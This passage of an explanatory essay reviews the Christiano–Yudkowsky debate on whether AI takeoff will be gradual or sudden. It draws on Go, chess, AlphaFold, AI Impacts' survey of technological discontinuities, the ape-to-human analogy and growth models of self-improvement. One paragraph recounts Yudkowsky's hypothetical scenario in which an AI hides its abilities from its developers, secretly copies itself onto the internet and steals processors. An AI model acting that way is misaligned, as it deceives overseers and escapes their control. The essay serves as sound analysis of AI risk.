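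### Go, chess and protein structures

Christiano worked through the history of computer Go himself and asked anyone who knew it better to correct him. He measured strength in stones, the handicap given to weaker players. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best were strong amateurs, at about fourth or fifth dan. About four years later, the first published version of AlphaGo was four to five stones stronger, including one stone from greater computing power during play, which put it almost exactly on the earlier trend.

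The jump came afterwards, when DeepMind's best later system, which Christiano called AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones. He first put it five or six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated using Elo points, a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year. DeepMind had therefore made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and ratings from a system's games against itself exaggerate gaps at the top. Even so, Christiano's final best guess was about ten years, which he conceded was a lot more than five.

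Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones as the measure of Go strength in hindsight, to make the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that DeepMind had put far more engineering into its prototype than anyone had put into a Go program before. The spending explanation therefore fits, but the jump was still large. Someone who saw AlphaGo arrive on schedule and expected Go programs to improve by another stone the following year would have been badly wrong within two years.

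Chess had received much more attention from programmers, and its record is smoother. Yudkowsky guessed, without a strong opinion, that a graph of chess progress would rise sharply for IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, level off, and rise again for DeepMind's systems. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no advance more than ten years ahead of trend in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The advance that stood out, in 2008, put the best program four years ahead. This is a weaker test of his guess than it looks, because the ratings leave out the two systems he had in mind, Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which were never on general release.

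Any lead DeepMind had in chess did not last. Adrien (2024) reports that LC0, a neural-network program that learns by playing itself, had reached a rating of 3,582 on the Swedish list. Stockfish, which relies more on calculating many moves ahead, was at 3,586. A program rated four points higher than its opponent should score about 50.6% in games between them.

Protein-structure prediction doesn't fit either account as neatly. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. On a scale of 0 to 100, the winners' median score for the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind raised it to just under 60 with the first AlphaFold in 2018, and to 87 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

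How early AlphaFold 2 arrived depends on which years set the trend. Winning scores had risen little in the decade to 2016, and if that pace had continued, AlphaFold 2 was decades early. But scores rose by almost 10 points a year from 2016 to 2018, which would make it about one year early. DeepMind entered a field where academic groups had been competing for a quarter of a century, although it probably brought more money and engineers than any of them had.

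In 2021, neither man thought AlphaFold 2 had yet changed much outside biology. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for, and guessed that its value was pretty small. Yudkowsky said that, unlike the first AlphaFold, it was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, but he blamed slow approval for the lack of wider effects. AlphaFold 2 is thus good evidence that an ability can jump, but little evidence about whether an effect as large as the ones in Christiano's argument can.

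### What AI Impacts found in the history of technology

Three cases that people already knew about can't show how common jumps are. The most systematic attempt to find out is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

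The researchers measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the previous trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump substantial if it was more than ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. They also judged by eye whether the old trend was clear enough to call the break "robust".

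They examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the project's account of the results, lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

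Several of these support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. The Wright Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they could cross about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Years of gradual improvement in speed therefore appeared all at once in the transatlantic record. Missiles broke the record in a similar way in 1957. Grace adds that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump, so a sudden effect need not be a surprise.

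Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Conventional explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But the researchers found no clear improvement over ordinary explosives in cost, though their evidence was weak. This is roughly what Christiano had said about destruction per dollar, and it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the answer depends on which graph one chooses. The size of the jump from the first transatlantic cable also depends on the measure. The cable was a jump of 2,085 years for a short message, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner.

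The pattern across different kinds of measure is more favourable to Christiano. AI Impacts distinguished measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the purpose of the whole activity, such as how much cotton a worker can clean.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Substantial jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
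| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Christiano predicts smooth growth in how useful AI is, not in every feature of it, so the third row comes closest to his claim. It contains only six trends, too few to be strong evidence. But some of the famous jumps in single features seem to have been of little use. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high (the previous record was about one mile) but was not very useful as a weapon.

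The survey gives three base rates that could be applied to AI. A large, robust jump occurred at some point in 32% of the trends. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average, but 14% of total progress. The 14% figure is the most relevant to takeoff because it approximates the chance that a technology passes a given level of performance during a jump. It is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They call their counts a loose upper bound. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

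Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried a less selective sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He judged that 12 of 50 technologies (24%) had plausibly seen a big jump. For comparison, he assumed that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%. A version of his table in the comments under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* counts aviation as a big jump because of the Wright brothers. AI Impacts could not test that directly, since its record of airspeeds begins with their 1903 Flyer. Over the next 73 years, the record contains only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, which fits Christiano's picture of an innovation that turned into an industry.

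None of this tests the claim Christiano relies on most, that jumps become rarer when people put more effort into improving something. Grace lists that as a question for later work. Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, chess and image recognition, and neither contained a substantial jump. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of contest results. Go is missing, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a description of it as a particularly important case to check, from AI Impacts' own list of research projects. Christiano estimates the advance in Go at about ten years of progress, which would put it right on the threshold for a substantial jump.

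### Which comparison to use, and who has made a prediction

Christiano compares AI to early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels, genome sequencing and "basically anything else", and says Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright Flyer would be as good an example as nuclear weapons. He also thinks people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. But he expects AI to be different from past technologies, and said he would worry about it much less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons.

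If Yudkowsky means that big jumps are common in fields that resemble AI, the survey and the record of Go are evidence for or against him. They count for very little if he means that AI is exceptional, and his case then depends on what intelligence is like. Christiano asked him which he meant, and in the 2021 conversations he seems to use both arguments. He treats AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as defeats for people who expected smooth progress, but he says he is more confident about what happens after AI has advanced far beyond its present level.

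Yudkowsky said his view allows for the prototype that ends the world to have no predecessor with 90% of the technology and a trillion dollars of earnings. Christiano's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, rules this out. Ruling something out makes a view easier to refute, because one clear counterexample is strong evidence against it. A view that merely allows for surprises loses credibility during a long run of smooth progress only if it made surprises more likely than the rival view did.

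Suppose, using invented figures, that Christiano's view gives each of ten fields a 5% chance of a jump, and Yudkowsky's gives each a 20% chance. If no field jumps, the result favours Christiano by more than five to one. If exactly one does, it hardly favours either. If two do, it favours Yudkowsky by about four to one. With figures like these, AlphaGo alone can't decide between the two views, and the fields that improved smoothly have to be counted too. If Yudkowsky also gives ordinary fields a 5% chance, and expects something different only from the last system, then jumps in those fields don't support his view over Christiano's, however many there are.

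Yudkowsky was reluctant to give figures like these. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected its usefulness to rise smoothly.

But Christiano's prediction is imprecise too, because people could disagree about which earlier systems count as doing "practically the same thing". Yudkowsky complained that the prediction could come true in many ways without leading to the future Christiano described. Christiano accepted one fairly strict version, in which the system that ends the world is a clear example of a technology already earning trillions of dollars. He was also willing to accept that the real disagreement had no visible consequences in advance, provided Yudkowsky then stopped claiming credit for predictions.

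## What the step from apes to humans shows about AI

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence is unlike other technologies is the human species. Humans and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for about seven million years, and where their DNA can be lined up, only about one letter in a hundred differs. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) puts the human brain at around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, though most comparisons find a ratio closer to three. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and flown to the Moon, and no other primate has got a tenth of the way to either. In his comments on "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky asked where there was a primate that could drive a car with only ten times a human's accident rate.

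Brain size alone doesn't seem to explain this. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander notes that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with fairly boring results. He also calculates that if animal intelligence has been evolving for 500 million years and AI research began in 1955, seven million years of evolution corresponds to about one year of AI research. A single year between chimp-level and human-level AI would be too short for a four-year doubling of world output, but Alexander calls the comparison forced.

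### The core of general intelligence

Yudkowsky explains the difference by saying that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have general intelligence. Building a reactor takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and knowledge of heat, none of which any animal's ancestors practised. Natural selection favoured early humans who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and much the same brains were later able to master these other subjects too.

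Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after the human and chimp lines split. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain can give it abilities in a great many fields at once. He told Christiano that in the design space of minds "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side", and he takes this as a fact about intelligence in general. If such a mechanism exists, AI researchers may find it too, perhaps before shallower systems have passed regulators and entered the economy.

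He doesn't claim to know exactly what the core contains. As an illustration, he supposes that chimpanzees already have perception they can direct in imagination, a store of concepts, and memory for events and for practised skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. An AI laboratory that assembled the same parts could then, unlike evolution, make the working brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast.

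*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds an argument from the pace of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder to achieve than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. But according to Yudkowsky, evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". He thought most of the gain came from better mental algorithms, because the path would have been much shorter if enlarging an *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to make a human. He also argued that the design of a mind must matter more than the number of minds, because no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output.

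In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he interprets brain growth in a similar way. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge a brain only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Because human ancestors' brains kept growing, he infers that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring had improved.

These arguments are better evidence against steeply diminishing returns to intelligence than for a sudden jump, since a steady climb would fit them too. The human line also had intermediate stages. Alexander points out that *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern people do. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

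### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because they were never selected to be good at it. The tasks they face overlap only a little with making tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes might have made them far better at these things, but selection did not favor those changes. Once such skills began to affect survival, selection could improve them quickly. Technological ability would then jump even if evolutionary fitness did not.

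He gives two reasons why natural selection would miss something so valuable. It cannot select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when the group gains a lot. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make simple improvements as they become available. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money.

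Christiano also argued that the more probable this story was beforehand, the less anyone can learn from the human example. Suppose someone who thinks intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection gives the story a 50% chance before looking at the evidence. If the story is true, a jump is expected, so this person must give a jump at least a 50% chance. Someone who believes in a core can give it at most a 100% chance, so seeing the jump can at most double the odds in favour of a core. If the story had only a 10% chance, seeing the jump could multiply the odds by up to ten.

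Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that prior. Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high prior. He accepted that progress towards generality should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for it. But he called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gave a reason to distrust the one known example and then went back to assuming smooth progress by default, without deriving any other curve.

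He thought the gradual view required a very particular curve, and he called this "asking for a specific miracle". Some AI would have to be general enough to double world output in four years but not to build a better AI, and it would have to arrive about four years before anyone found something deeper.

Christiano's reply weakens the main reason for treating AI as an exception to the record of other technologies, in which large jumps are uncommon but far from unknown. Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly, but he hasn't derived a curve either. His claim that the core will turn up before shallower AI changes the economy is also a claim about the order of events. The human example can't establish it, because no one was investing in making apes useful while humans evolved.

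Christiano's reply also has a gap, which *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out: aiming directly at a goal produces smooth progress only if the range of possible designs allows it. If every design slightly short of the best is almost worthless, engineers will see a jump however hard they try. Bensinger's objection in the discussion between Christiano and colleagues applies here too, since we can't tell from how inventions usually develop whether there is an algorithm for scientific reasoning that needs little compute.

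In the discussion under his post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a thought experiment to separate the two explanations. He imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they built one. The monkeys should improve much more steadily than our ancestors did if evolution wasn't selecting for the right thing, but they should also jump if intelligence itself has a threshold. Ngo leaned slightly towards a jump. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, expected steady progress, and both thought Christiano would too.

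Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with apes deserves little weight. He also noticed that Yudkowsky keeps returning to it, despite recommending that people reason about how AI works instead of using analogies.

### Universality thresholds

Writers on AI sometimes call the decisive property *universality*. Hall used the word for a level of ability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. Christiano uses it similarly, to describe a system that would learn on its own and reach any level of ability given enough time.

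Christiano thinks AI will become universal early, while it is still much weaker than people. If universality is so valuable, he argues, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it. He suspected in 2018 that developers could already build a universal AI if they tried, but that it would be too slow to be worth having. He disagrees with the common picture of early AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks each year, in which AI becomes universal only once it is strong in every other way, and everything then changes at once.

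*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a sharp threshold by comparing general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete set of rules can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and rules that fall just short are different in kind. But the comparison also helps Christiano, because a system can be universal in principle and still take far too long to do anything useful. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid live or die according to their neighbours, is Turing-complete but too slow for practical computing.

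Yudkowsky said it was "very plausibly true" that the first universal AI would have a simpler brain than an ape's. He didn't think this made the takeoff gradual, because an exciting result attracts money, and once the project has 100 times as much computing power, nothing guarantees another five years before it becomes dangerous. He also expected the first universal AI to have strengths that our ancestors lacked when they began to think deeply, such as writing computer code, doing precise arithmetic, and becoming superhuman at Go after a day of playing against itself.

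This is a good objection to treating the first universal AI as if it were as weak as an early human. But the same strengths would make such a system worth selling, probably even before it was universal. That is how Christiano expects money to come in early.

### How much of the human advantage is culture

Human brains have probably changed little in the past 10,000 years, while people developed farming, writing and science. The progress from handaxes to nuclear reactors therefore came almost entirely from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. But chimpanzees that grow up among people don't absorb that knowledge, so the brain matters too. No one can say what percentage of humans' advantage comes from each, because neither is much use without the other.

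Ngo thought chimpanzees had good general cognitive and social skills but lacked cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations and gave each a rough probability of being the most important.

- Culture is not very useful until a species is already good at other things (40%).
- Culture would have been useful earlier, but natural selection passed it over (45%). Language needs both a speaker and a listener, for example, and speakers may lie.
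- Cultural skills are complicated, and a species can't easily develop them without other advanced skills (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's reply well. Ngo's main evidence for the first concerns errors in copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first to get it wrong is, on average, the tenth. At 95% it is the twentieth, and at 99% the hundredth. Steady improvement in copying could therefore make a species' store of knowledge grow very suddenly, even if selection had favoured culture all along.

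Ngo gave 50% to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout. He gave only 30% to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Researchers neglected neural networks for years, for example, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimpanzee. If people find an important idea late, they may already have enough computing power for it to cause a large jump.

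A commenter pointed out that Christiano's reply seems to need both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15%. But Ngo moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because at each stage of the argument he had become less sure that he was still asking the right question. Shah thought Ngo had misread the reply, which in Shah's view depends on what people select for. Even if people were as dumb as evolution, Shah would still expect a continuous takeoff if they judged AI systems by their usefulness.

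Culture also makes the comparison with machines less direct. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, and part of the human jump came from keeping that knowledge. A language model is trained on an enormous written record from the start, so its developers already have much of this gain and can't be surprised by it later. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related version of the analogy. In that version, evolution slowly built brains that could learn far faster than evolution, and AI training will likewise build something inside the AI that learns far faster than training does.

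Culture could still produce a later jump. Yudkowsky counts writing and science among the thresholds after which improvements begin to compound. An AI that could learn lasting lessons from its own work could pass them to every copy of itself without error, and by Ngo's arithmetic the chain would never break. In 2021 Yudkowsky was drafting a story in which a technique that looks like only a 20% improvement makes continuous learning "work at all" in another project, whose AI then accumulates knowledge.

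### Cheetahs, robots and a pile of G

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to human intelligence in an exchange published in February 2022. They began with EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from much less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky at first thought the advance might falsify Christiano's view, but he dropped that idea when the gain looked more like fourfold over two years, and later told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". Christiano also stated clearly that he expects AI that transforms the world to come from a field with more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021.

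Yudkowsky thought humans looked very much like something investors would have neglected. He described general intelligence as a product called G, which brains manufacture. In his view, a small amount of G is worth little, and it takes a very large amount to beat a specialist. A thousand years ago, cheetahs could still outrun anything people had. An investor who wanted faster cheetahs, and was free to copy other species, would have studied falcons and ignored humans until very late. He thought AI investors might likewise fund profitable robots and underfund the approach that leads to general intelligence, because that approach doesn't make better robots until the world is about to end.

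Christiano granted that human evolution looked more like Yudkowsky's account in one respect, since a single species took nearly everything. But he thought the cheetah story was about the wrong event, the point when an AI makes a better robot. He cares about when AI can replace the people who design robots. Evolution has no equivalent, because the cheetah's ancestors couldn't hire humans to run a breeding programme. He expects general AI to be mediocre before it is great, and thinks the mediocre version will be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, probably for years. Yudkowsky answered that if AI is replacing human designers, the world is about to end or has already ended.

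Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about animals. Christiano thinks human brains are better than other animals' at almost everything, including moving a body. He predicted that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat a real elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement about AI. Christiano said that being wrong about it would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but wouldn't persuade him of a fast takeoff on its own. He also said he was a little scared to ask zoologists, who could say which of them is nearer the truth about motor control.

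In Yudkowsky's picture, the core appears when enough pieces come together and a "central thing to general intelligence" starts working. People may have to push it along at first, but later it gathers speed by itself. He contrasted this with turning a dial up by 50% and having things happen 50% faster.

### Language models as a test

In 2021 the best-known general AI was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Yudkowsky called its generality "weirdly shallow". Gradient descent, which trains such models by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, had let it memorise simple patterns from more text than any animal could take in. It could therefore cover a very wide range of subjects, but he thought it was less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

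In their conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether this was evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and he thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But this did not convince Yudkowsky that developers could reach human-equivalent performance just by extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and training it on 10 trillion samples.

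Events since then fit Christiano's account of generality better. Language models could write about almost anything before they could finish a long piece of work, and coding agents built on them can now do software tasks that take a person hours. Generality came early, in a weak form that was still useful enough to sell. The cheetah story fits less well, because investors did not overlook the companies that built general models.

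Yudkowsky had allowed for this in 2021, when he wrote that shallow learning had opened "an alternate avenue toward some cognitive domains" and that the deeper mechanism was still there to be found. But if so, success with shallow systems can't count as evidence against a core, and it is hard to say what would. He also remarked that many abilities seemed to appear together between GPT-2 and GPT-3. His view leads one to expect that kind of jump from a small change in design, but OpenAI had made the model about 100 times larger.

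It would be stronger evidence for a core if a modest change to a model's design suddenly made it capable in many fields it had not been trained in. If models instead reach human depth through a long series of ordinary improvements, there will be little need to posit a core to explain their abilities.

The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book depends less on the answer, because it doesn't require language models to contain the core already. The coding agents and hacking skill they pointed to a year later could come from either kind of system.

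In another of the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said people know from human evolution that at some sufficiently high level things go "whooosh". Christiano replied that developers can measure how well an AI can advance AI further without human input, and that he expects this ability, like others, to improve gradually.

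## Whether AI that improves AI speeds up gradually or suddenly

Christiano used that reply to predict that when AI overtakes people as the main source of AI progress, it will be improving itself at roughly the speed at which people had been improving it. AI systems start out much slower than people at making better AI and then get faster, so they overtake people when the two are about equally fast. If AI could have gone much faster at that point, he argued, it would have taken over the work earlier.

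Suppose human researchers without AI double the efficiency of AI software every year, so that the same performance takes half as much computing power. This is about the rate Christiano expected. The doubling time gets shorter as AI systems contribute research of their own.

| AI's contribution, compared with that of human researchers | Combined pace | Time to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months |
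| One tenth | 1.1 | 10.9 months |
| Half | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Equal | 2 | 6 months |
| Four times | 5 | 2.4 months |

The table doesn't show how long these changes take, which is what the disagreement is about. AI could take ten years to move from the second row to the last, or ten days. Christiano granted that there are possible models in which AI goes quickly from much slower than people to much faster, and he wanted Yudkowsky to give him one. A reader of the exchange suggested a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it along at one kilometre an hour, and when somebody fits the part it accelerates to a hundred, so it never cruises at twenty. Another reader answered that the first steam engines were weak and inefficient, and pumped water for about a century before one could move itself along a track.

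In a 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued for a more gradual speedup. He said that improving AI is one activity among many, so AI should become superhuman at it at about the same time as at other work. He guessed, with made-up numbers, that AI would surpass people at 15–60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Within research, too, AI would take over some parts while people still added value in others, which would spread the acceleration over years. He also predicted that when AI has doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems should be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion.

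Christiano thought MIRI pictured an AI that improves some parts of its own design, then runs out of easy gains because it has relied on people for the other parts. A single innovation later lets it improve enough of the design that each gain leads to more. Until then, people do most of the research and the world looks fairly normal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he called it mostly unjustified to expect this sudden acceleration before AI makes superhuman contributions in other areas, including alignment research.

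Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as special because people have never done it. They can't read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. In older writing he also argued that people are worse at programming than their intelligence would suggest because evolution gave them no "codic cortex", a brain area for code like the one for sight. Christiano replied that the AI systems now writing software learn to do so with much the same styles and tools as people. That is a fair point about how these systems work, but they still have the advantage of being copyable.

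### How gradual growth can end in an explosion

A simple equation describes growth that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and c sets the overall speed. The exponent p determines how much a more capable AI helps with the next improvement. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time for all the doublings is finite.

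The next table starts each case with a doubling that takes a year.

| p | First four doublings (months) | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | about 15 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 3 years 5 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

Christiano expected yearly doublings with people alone, six-month doublings once AI did most of the work, and "roughly hyperbolic" growth from there. The last row is the simplest curve through his numbers. Starting from A = 1, it reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18 and 8 after 21, and it has no finite value at 24. Christiano is known for predicting slow takeoff, but he also predicts an explosion. His takeoff is gradual because anyone measuring A could see the doublings getting shorter over the year and a half beforehand.

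Nobody in this debate expects any quantity to become infinite, since the curve is supposed to fit only until chips, data or ideas run short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of self-improving AI, raises the more awkward problem that p depends on how one measures A. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, which corresponds to p = 0. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, and the same programs' odds have grown exponentially, which corresponds to p = 1. An argument about whether growth in "intelligence" is explosive therefore means little until both sides agree on a scale. Software efficiency has a natural scale, because doubling it halves the computing needed for the same result.

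The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* why it might not. Even if AI did all of the research, progress could slow down if each idea is much harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

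### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. In a 2021 discussion with him, Yudkowsky objected that even simple continuous models don't behave that way, giving the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Yudkowsky said there was a "very huge gap" between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He left out the arithmetic, which is repeated multiplication starting from 1.

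| k | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |

When improvements compound over many rounds, two systems whose gains per round differ by a fifth of one per cent can end up almost half a billion times apart. If AI research works like this, an AI whose improvements are almost enough to sustain the next round looks like a dead end, while a barely better one improves rapidly. Christiano would be right that the mediocre system came first, but it would have given little warning of the rapid improvement that followed.

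How sudden this is depends on how long a generation lasts and how far k rises above 1. If a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, 10,000 of them pass in one second. An AI generation includes designing, training, testing and deploying a new system. If that takes three months, 1,000 generations take 250 years, and nobody would notice the difference between a k of 0.999 and one of 1.001. For a sudden takeoff at that pace, k has to be well above 1. At k = 2, ten generations multiply the starting value by about 1,000 in two and a half years, and at k = 10, three generations do so in nine months.

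Real reactors illustrate the point about time. Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons in a uranium reactor emerge late, by seconds or more, but operators rely on them to control the reactor. As long as the reactor needs these late neutrons to keep the reaction going, its power at k = 1.001 takes about a minute to double or triple, which gives the operators time to adjust it. In a bomb, the reaction ends long before any late neutron appears.

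How fast k rises also matters. Suppose k starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 with each three-month generation. It passes 1 towards the end of the first year. The accumulated product shrinks at first, recovers its starting value only around the middle of the second year, and reaches about 24 by the end of the third. The takeoff still looks gradual, even though the chain reaction has crossed the critical point.

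Yudkowsky argues from history that a mediocre self-improving AI would come only shortly before a great one. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to being just able to put together AI systems. Because that is very short in evolutionary time, he concluded that the gap between the two AIs would be about a month, or possibly an hour. Alexander's scale for the step from apes to humans equates seven million years of evolution with one year of AI research, which would make 10,000 years about half a day. But those 10,000 years also contained some 400 human generations, each of which learned from the last and added to its knowledge. If the number of rounds is what matters, and each round of AI research takes weeks, then 400 rounds won't fit into a month.

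He also sketched one way that k might jump. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The next version works on its own design and becomes substantially better at that work. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing power, and it builds a system whose intelligence is deep and general. That system realises it should hide its abilities from people, puts a secret copy of itself on the internet, and steals processors to run experiments. In this story, k rises because the developers suddenly add hardware and the kind of system changes, and self-improvement only amplifies the result.

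Christiano replied in 2022 that k > 1, the point where each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement, "isn't a key threshold" on his view. He thinks AI passes it well before takeoff, while the process is still slow compared with people, and that the process can be forecast by extrapolating from the progress people make. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of the next round of research with how much harder that research has become. When the number passes 1, small improvements start to amplify from one round to the next, but the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero, so a laboratory might not be able to tell at first that it had crossed the threshold. A laboratory could just as easily think it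 had crossed the threshold when it hadn't, because hiring more people and buying more chips can produce very fast progress with the number still below 1.

A threshold can therefore exist without producing a visible jump, and Burtsev's result weakens the argument that crossing a critical threshold makes progress sudden. The result doesn't rule out a single discovery that moves the number from 0.5 to 3. Growth models can't show whether such discoveries exist, which is the earlier question about a core of general intelligence.

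Soares accepted much of this. He told Christiano that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for him. He expected the decisive change to come when AI crossed either the threshold that separates humans from chimpanzees or the threshold for self-improvement, whichever came first, and he thought there might be other thresholds that nobody can foresee. He thought self-improvement would be easier for a cleanly designed mind than for the huge, opaque networks that companies train, so it might play no part until the danger had passed, although his median guess was that some would be involved. He also apologised because he and Yudkowsky had probably conflated these thresholds in the past. Christiano had estimated that self-improvement accounted for about a quarter of the whole disagreement. After Soares's answer, its share looks smaller, at least between the two of them, and the comparison with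 apes seems to account for more.

### The length of a generation

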